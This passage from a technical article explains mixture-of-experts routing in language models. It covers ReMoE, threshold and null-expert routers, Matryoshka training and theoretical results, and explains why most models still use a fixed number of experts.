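DeepSeek's engineers also saw sudden spikes in the training loss, which they traced to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. The routing seemed to make these values worse. Going back to an earlier state of the model helped only temporarily. Limiting the size of certain values inside the experts worked, as did choosing the experts with a slightly older version of the model's weights. Using older weights slows training by about 20%, so they do this only for a while after a spike. *DeepSeek-V4* says that nobody fully understands why these measures work.

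Experts also adapt to the number of other experts they work with. *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025) started from a model that had used one expert per layer for a trillion tokens, and continued training copies of it for 80 billion tokens with different values of k. The copy trained with k = 6 averaged 57.0 on a set of benchmarks, but its score fell to 45.4 when it was run with a single expert per layer. A copy trained with k = 1 scored 54.2. The k = 6 copy had lost much of its original ability to work with one expert, after less than a tenth as much training as the original model had received. Top-k SAEs overfit to k in a similar way, but they deteriorate mainly when k is raised well above its training value.

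### Can people read an expert as a meaningful unit?

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues reported that experts tend to specialise in particular kinds of syntax and meaning. Ahrac and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. When an expert processes a token, gradient descent adds a multiple of the token's activation vector to both the expert's router vector and its input weights. Over time, both come to resemble the tokens the expert has processed.

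Their measurements support this. In three open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and OLMoE, a higher router score went with a stronger response inside the expert. In OLMoE, this link was already present after 5,000 training steps. They also removed the router vector's direction from the input of the selected experts, without changing the selection or the weights. In 15 of OLMoE's 16 layers, this raised the loss at least 1.6 times as much as removing a typical comparison direction. The router built from running averages had only 2.6% higher perplexity than the best learned router. Much of what a router learns is therefore to group similar tokens.

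They argue that the load-balancing loss damages this structure because it sends a gradient from every token to every router vector. The average cosine between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 with the loss, depending on the layer, and 0.13 to 0.32 with biases. But the similarity may be less harmful than it looks, because a component shared by all router vectors shifts every expert's score by the same amount, which changes neither the ranking nor the softmax weights. This would fit the small difference in perplexity between the two models.

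In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025), Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues prove for a simplified regression problem that experts specialise in different clusters of the data and that the router learns to send each input to a matching expert. But several experts can specialise in the same cluster, and a fixed k may then leave some of them redundant. The Matryoshka study found more overlap between experts in models trained with a fixed k.

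Even load also makes experts unlike single concepts, whose frequencies vary enormously. In Qwen3 235B-A22B, perfectly balanced experts would each process 6.3% of all tokens, whereas the average latent in an SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32 is active on 0.1%. If one of the Qwen3 experts received every token with a property that occurs on 0.1% of tokens, those would make up only 1.6% of the tokens it processed, so most tokens in a sample would lack the property.

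## What happens when a router may choose how many experts to use?

A top-k router's output can change abruptly when its scores barely change. Suppose a layer runs one of two experts, with router probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A small parameter update that reverses the two probabilities replaces the first expert's output with the second's, still multiplied by 0.51. The change can be large because a router score only predicts how useful an expert will be, and two experts with equal scores can compute entirely different things. In an SAE, by contrast, swapping two latents with nearly equal values hardly changes the error if their directions are perpendicular.

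Wang, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *ReMoE*, remove the jump by giving each expert the weight

$$g_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(r_i \cdot x),$$

where $r_i$ is the expert's router vector and $x$ is the token's activation vector. An expert's weight now falls to zero before the expert switches off. If the weights change from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), a different expert is active but the output hardly moves. Each expert's state depends only on its own score, so the number of active experts can vary between tokens.

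### A penalty that adjusts itself

Nothing in the ReLU limits the number of active experts, and a model without a limit tends to use more of them. ReMoE therefore adds an L1 penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\, g_i,$$

averaged over tokens and layers. The factor $f_i$ is the expert's share of tokens divided by its intended share, so an expert that is active twice as often as intended incurs twice the penalty per unit of weight. The same term thus controls both sparsity and load balance.

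After each training step, the method multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.2 if too many experts were active on average, and divides it by 1.2 if too few were. Because $\lambda$ starts at $10^{-8}$ and takes 100 increases in a row to reach about 0.8, most experts are active on most tokens for roughly the first 100 of 60,000 steps. The average number of active experts then stays close to the target, much as BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents in an SAE.

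### ReMoE against top-k

Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of router on about 30 billion tokens, with one active expert per token on average, and gave the top-k models extra steps to match ReMoE's total computation. ReMoE had a lower validation loss at every size and number of experts. The table gives average accuracy on seven benchmarks, and on the six other than BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. BoolQ scores were erratic. For example, the top-k model's score fell from 57.6 to 46.4 when the number of experts doubled from 8 to 16.

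| Active parameters | Experts | Top-k | ReMoE | Top-k, no BoolQ | ReMoE, no BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 182M | 4 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 36.4 | 36.7 |
| 182M | 8 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| 182M | 16 | 38.5 | 41.1 | 37.2 | 39.0 |
| 182M | 32 | 39.8 | 41.6 | 37.7 | 38.6 |
| 182M | 64 | 41.1 | 41.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 |
| 182M | 128 | 41.1 | 42.1 | 38.5 | 39.7 |
| 469M | 8 | 43.7 | 43.9 | 42.0 | 41.4 |
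| 978M | 8 | 44.9 | 45.2 | 42.6 | 43.2 |

ReMoE's advantage is usually about one point when BoolQ is excluded, but it disappears for the middle-sized model. Part of the advantage comes from ReMoE's dense start. When Wang and colleagues gave top-k models a similar start, the gap in validation loss shrank by about half with 8 experts and by a quarter to a third with 32 or 128.

The experiments in the table also favour ReMoE because they use only one active expert per token, so swapping it for another replaces the layer's whole routed output. Recent models typically run several smaller experts per token, so each swap changes less. When Wang and colleagues split each of the 8 experts into 8 smaller ones and ran 8 of the resulting 64, top-k and ReMoE had nearly equal benchmark averages (41.4 and 41.3), though ReMoE still had the lower validation loss.

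ReMoE depends less on load balancing than the top-k model does. Removing load balancing lowered the top-k model's average score by 2.0 points and ReMoE's by 0.5, although some of ReMoE's experts then went unused. ReMoE's experts were also more specialised. In one middle layer, one of the eight experts received more than half of the tokens from scientific papers, code and a programming forum, and many of its most typical tokens were code words such as "variable" and "env". The top-k model used its experts about equally across most kinds of text.

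### Does shrinkage matter in a router?

ReMoE's L1 penalty shrinks every active router weight, just as an L1 penalty shrinks every active feature in an SAE. In an SAE, this biases a value that an analyst wants to read, and the decoder usually can't compensate because its directions have a fixed length. A router weight has no true value to recover, and if the penalty halves the router's weights for an expert, training can double that expert's output so that the layer's output stays the same.

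The soft threshold subtracts a constant, so no fixed rescaling of the experts can undo it for every token. But the experts and later layers train with the reduced weights and can adapt to them, so shrinkage is probably a minor problem here. Wang and colleagues don't compare ReMoE with a penalty that avoids shrinking large weights, though.

Shrinking the weights and growing the experts' outputs to match could bring the penalty close to zero without making the selection sparser, as in an SAE whose decoder directions can grow freely. A fixed $\lambda$ would therefore be unsuitable. Late in training, the penalty term slowly falls while $\lambda$ slowly rises, and their product stays roughly constant, as we would expect if this rescaling were happening.

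A JumpReLU would avoid the shrinkage but bring back the jump at the cutoff. That trade is often worthwhile in an SAE because the values matter to the analyst, but in a router, small weights near the cutoff make switching between experts smooth.

### Which tokens get more experts?

ReMoE uses more experts on rare tokens, such as the copyright sign, and fewer on common ones, such as "the" and line breaks. *ProbMoE* (2026), which uses a different router that also varies the number of experts, reports the same pattern over 656,000 tokens. Wang and colleagues compare this pattern to a Huffman code, which gives common symbols short codes and rare ones long codes.

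Rare tokens are not necessarily the ones that make prediction difficult. The router chooses experts based on the current token, while the model has to predict the next one. The word after "the" is often hard to guess, yet "the" gets few experts. *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that computation is more closely linked to difficulty in a model that learned to skip experts after its original training. That model uses more computation when its next-token prediction is uncertain, and less on code and mathematical expressions than on ordinary prose. The amount of computation depends more on the individual token than on the difficulty of the whole task.

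### Adding experts until the router is confident

A fixed budget ignores how confident the router is. *LiME* (2026) notes that such a budget treats a top-ranked expert with a probability of 90% the same as one with 15%. *Harder Tasks Need More Experts* (Huang, An and colleagues, 2024) instead adds experts, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 40%, the router activates one expert if the probabilities are 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, but two if they are 30%, 28%, 22% and 20%.

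The model could get more computation by making its router less confident. If the router gave 16 experts equal probability and the threshold were 50%, the model would run eight of them. Huang and colleagues discourage this by adding a small penalty on the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are all equal.

The models had 16 experts per layer and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The threshold router averaged 42.3 on five benchmarks with about 1.76 active experts per token, compared with 41.6 for a top-2 router. Over 60% of that gain came from one benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 23.3 to 25.6. The threshold router did not show a comparable reduction in active experts during training, because it used more than two per token for much of the first 60 billion tokens.

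This method varies the number of experts but keeps the discontinuity. When the running total falls just short of the threshold, another expert switches on, possibly with a large weight.

### Experts that do nothing

An ordinary top-k router can use a variable number of experts per token if some of the experts are null, meaning that they require no computation. *AdaMoE* (Zeng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) adds null experts and raises k. If a layer has eight real and eight null experts and k is 4, a token can use anywhere from zero to four real experts. A load-balancing loss that covers both kinds keeps the average number of real experts per token near two. Unlike expert-choice routing, this method doesn't use information from later tokens.

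Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mixtral 8x7B, which normally runs two experts per token, on six tasks. With null experts, the model averaged 85.4% accuracy using 1.66 real experts per token and 15% less computation, compared with 84.6% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy fell slightly on two tasks.

A comparison at equal computation shows whether a variable number of experts helps more clearly than a result that combines fewer experts with higher accuracy. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with models that process images and text. The router computes a single null score and enters many copies of it in the top-k selection. A real expert runs only if its score is among the k highest and exceeds the null score, so the null score acts as a threshold that the router sets for each token.

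The larger models trained on 209 billion tokens. One always used four experts, and the other used up to eight but was meant to average four:

| Task group | Always four | Up to eight, four on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing at objects | 75.7 | 76.4 |
| Reading text in images | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| General | 70.6 | 71.2 |

Kilian and colleagues argue that null experts should never hurt, because a router can always learn to pick the same number of real experts for every token. In shorter runs with an intended average of two real experts per token, training loss kept falling as they added null experts. But benchmark scores peaked when about half to two thirds of the selected experts were real, and fell below the fixed-k baseline when only a quarter were.

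In the most extreme setting, image tokens filled 4% of their 12 slots with real experts, and text tokens filled 19%. Since 74% of the tokens came from images, this implies an average of about 0.95 real experts per token instead of the intended two. The balancing loss encourages the target but does not enforce it, so the models with the most null experts may have used less computation than planned, which could partly explain their lower scores. The router's tendency to use fewer real experts for image tokens also suggests that the benefit would be smaller on text alone, where tokens differ less.

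*LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) applies the idea to a language model with 560 billion parameters from the Chinese company Meituan. In each layer, the router picks 12 experts for each token. On average, eight of these are real experts, and the rest are pass-through experts, which return their input unchanged. A controller adjusts the real experts' selection biases, and after about 20 billion tokens it held the average within 1% of the target. Without such control, the model used the pass-through experts too little. Each token activates between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters, with an average of about 27 billion. In a smaller test, letting the number of real experts vary gave a lower validation loss than fixing it at eight, with the same average computation.

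### One model for several budgets

After Matryoshka training, an operator, instead of the router, can choose how many experts to use. In the most effective version in *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization*, every layer uses a random number of experts, k, from 1 to 6 at each training step. The highest-ranked expert must then be useful alone, and the next ones must add to it. The study applied this method to its 20-billion-parameter model, which has 96 experts per layer, and used the same amount of further training as for each copy trained with a fixed k.

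| Experts per layer in use | Copy trained for that k | Matryoshka model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 | 56.1 | 56.7 |
| 6 | 57.0 | 56.7 |

A single model matches four specialised ones to within about half a point, and avoids the large drop that occurs when copies trained with a higher k are run with one expert. A company could run six experts when it has spare capacity and two when it is busy. Every token still gets the same number of experts at any given setting, so this solves a different problem from ReMoE or null experts.

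The operator can also set a different k for each layer. With two experts in every layer, the average was 56.1. Adding a third expert in the first half of the layers raised it to 56.4, while adding one in the second half left it almost unchanged. The study concludes that early layers matter more. Removing experts gives weaker evidence for this, since the average was 55.4 after cuts in the first half and 55.5 after cuts in the second. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their threshold router, which used more experts in lower layers and only about one in the top layer.

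### Do sparse mixtures need less data?

A top-k layer uses only a few experts per input, so one might expect it to need fewer training examples than a dense mixture, which runs every expert on every input. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026), in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples*, prove that in the worst case it does not. For $N$ experts with $d_e$ parameters each, a router with $d_r$ parameters and $n$ training examples, the estimation error of a dense mixture is at most of the order

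$$\frac{N d_e + d_r}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. The bounds for top-k and for threshold routing have the same main term plus a cost for learning the selection. For the usual linear router, that cost is no larger in order than the router's own term.

The number of active experts doesn't appear in the main term because different inputs use different experts, and training has to learn them all. Suppose each of $N$ linear experts handles an equal, separate share of the data. Each then learns $d_e$ parameters from $n/N$ examples, so its error is proportional to $d_e/(n/N) = N d_e/n$. Ghosh and colleagues use a similar case to prove that no estimation method can achieve a lower order of error when the experts are linear. With 64 experts of 1,000 parameters each and two active, each input uses only 2,000 expert parameters, but training must estimate all 64,000.

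They also show that learning can fail when a router has unlimited freedom. In their example, one expert always outputs 1, the other always outputs −1, and the router's preference between them oscillates arbitrarily fast as the input changes. A dense mixture averages the two outputs, so tiny changes in preference have tiny effects. With a top-1 router, the same changes switch the output between 1 and −1, and no amount of data guarantees a small error. The bounds therefore assume a limit on how many different selections a router can produce on a given sample.

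The results apply to regression with bounded experts, Gaussian noise and an estimator that finds the best possible fit. Language-model training meets none of these conditions exactly, and gradient descent may learn some mixtures more easily than others. Ghosh and colleagues' experiments used only four experts and didn't vary that number or k. Their threshold routers ended up activating barely more than one expert. The experiments roughly support the predicted decline in error with more data, but they don't test the claim about sparsity.

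*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a top-k mixture with any fixed k can approximate every bounded continuous function as closely as desired, given enough experts, even if each expert outputs only a constant. The router can divide the inputs into finer regions as experts are added, so a small budget doesn't limit which of these functions the layer can approximate.

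In their analysis, how much the jumps matter depends on how error is measured. Suppose two mixtures use the same two experts, but one switches between them at 0.50 and the other at 0.51. For inputs between those points, their outputs differ by the full size of the jump, however close together the points are. The mixtures are therefore far apart when measured by the largest error over all inputs, but close when measured by the average error, because few inputs lie between the two points. Top-k can perform well on average despite its discontinuity if few tokens are near a routing boundary.

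Another theoretical result does use a variable number of experts. In the regression problem of Kawata and colleagues, the data come from several clusters that share one component, but its effects cancel out across clusters. A mixture of experts can learn this structure efficiently, unlike a single ordinary network. Their proof begins with top-1 routing, then switches to a rule that runs every expert with a score of at least zero. The switch avoids the redundant experts that a fixed k can leave.

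### Why most routers still use a fixed k

*Route Experts by Sequence, not by Token* (2025) calls top-k the de facto standard in modern language models. One advantage is a predictable cost. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), which describes models with a fixed number of active experts, gives the forward computation of a mixture-of-experts layer as

$$2\,d\,N + 6\,d\,(k\,h + h_s)$$

operations per token, where $d$ is the length of the activation vector, $N$ the number of routed experts, $h$ the width of each and $h_s$ the width of the shared expert. The first term is the router, and the second is the experts. With $d$ = 2,048 and $h$ = 1,024, each additional active expert adds about 12.6 million operations.

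When the number of experts varies by token, only the average is fixed. If the count averages eight with a standard deviation of three, as in LongCat-Flash, and tokens vary independently, the standard deviation of the total for a batch of 32 tokens is about 7% of the mean, compared with 38% for a single token. Larger batches smooth out the variation, but a system that must respond quickly to each user still has to allow for tokens that use many experts. ReMoE sets no upper limit, so a token can use every expert. LongCat-Flash's limit of 12 slots keeps the maximum number of active parameters only 16% above the average, because attention and other parts of the model run on every token.

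Using fewer experts per token also doesn't save a proportional amount of time. Suppose a layer has 128 equally popular experts and processes 64 tokens together. With eight experts per token, about 98% of the experts receive at least one token, and with six, about 95% do. Going from eight to six cuts the arithmetic in the experts by a quarter, but the chips still have to load nearly all the same weights from memory. When loading takes most of the time, as it often does while a model generates text, users would notice little difference. *DynaMoE* (2026), another method with a variable number of experts, states that its efficiency claims refer to the computation in active experts, not to measured speed.

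These obstacles are manageable. ReMoE's measured speed was within 4% of top-k's on up to eight graphics processors, and LongCat-Flash generates over 100 tokens per second. But the quality gains are mostly around a point or less on benchmarks, and builders have to tune a controller or an extra loss to get them. Fixed-k routers are already difficult to balance, and the software for them is well established. Builders may find it easier to add a variable expert count to a finished model, as *Post-Trained MoE Can Skip Half Experts via Self-Distillation* does, because they can measure the savings on their own hardware without risking an expensive training run.
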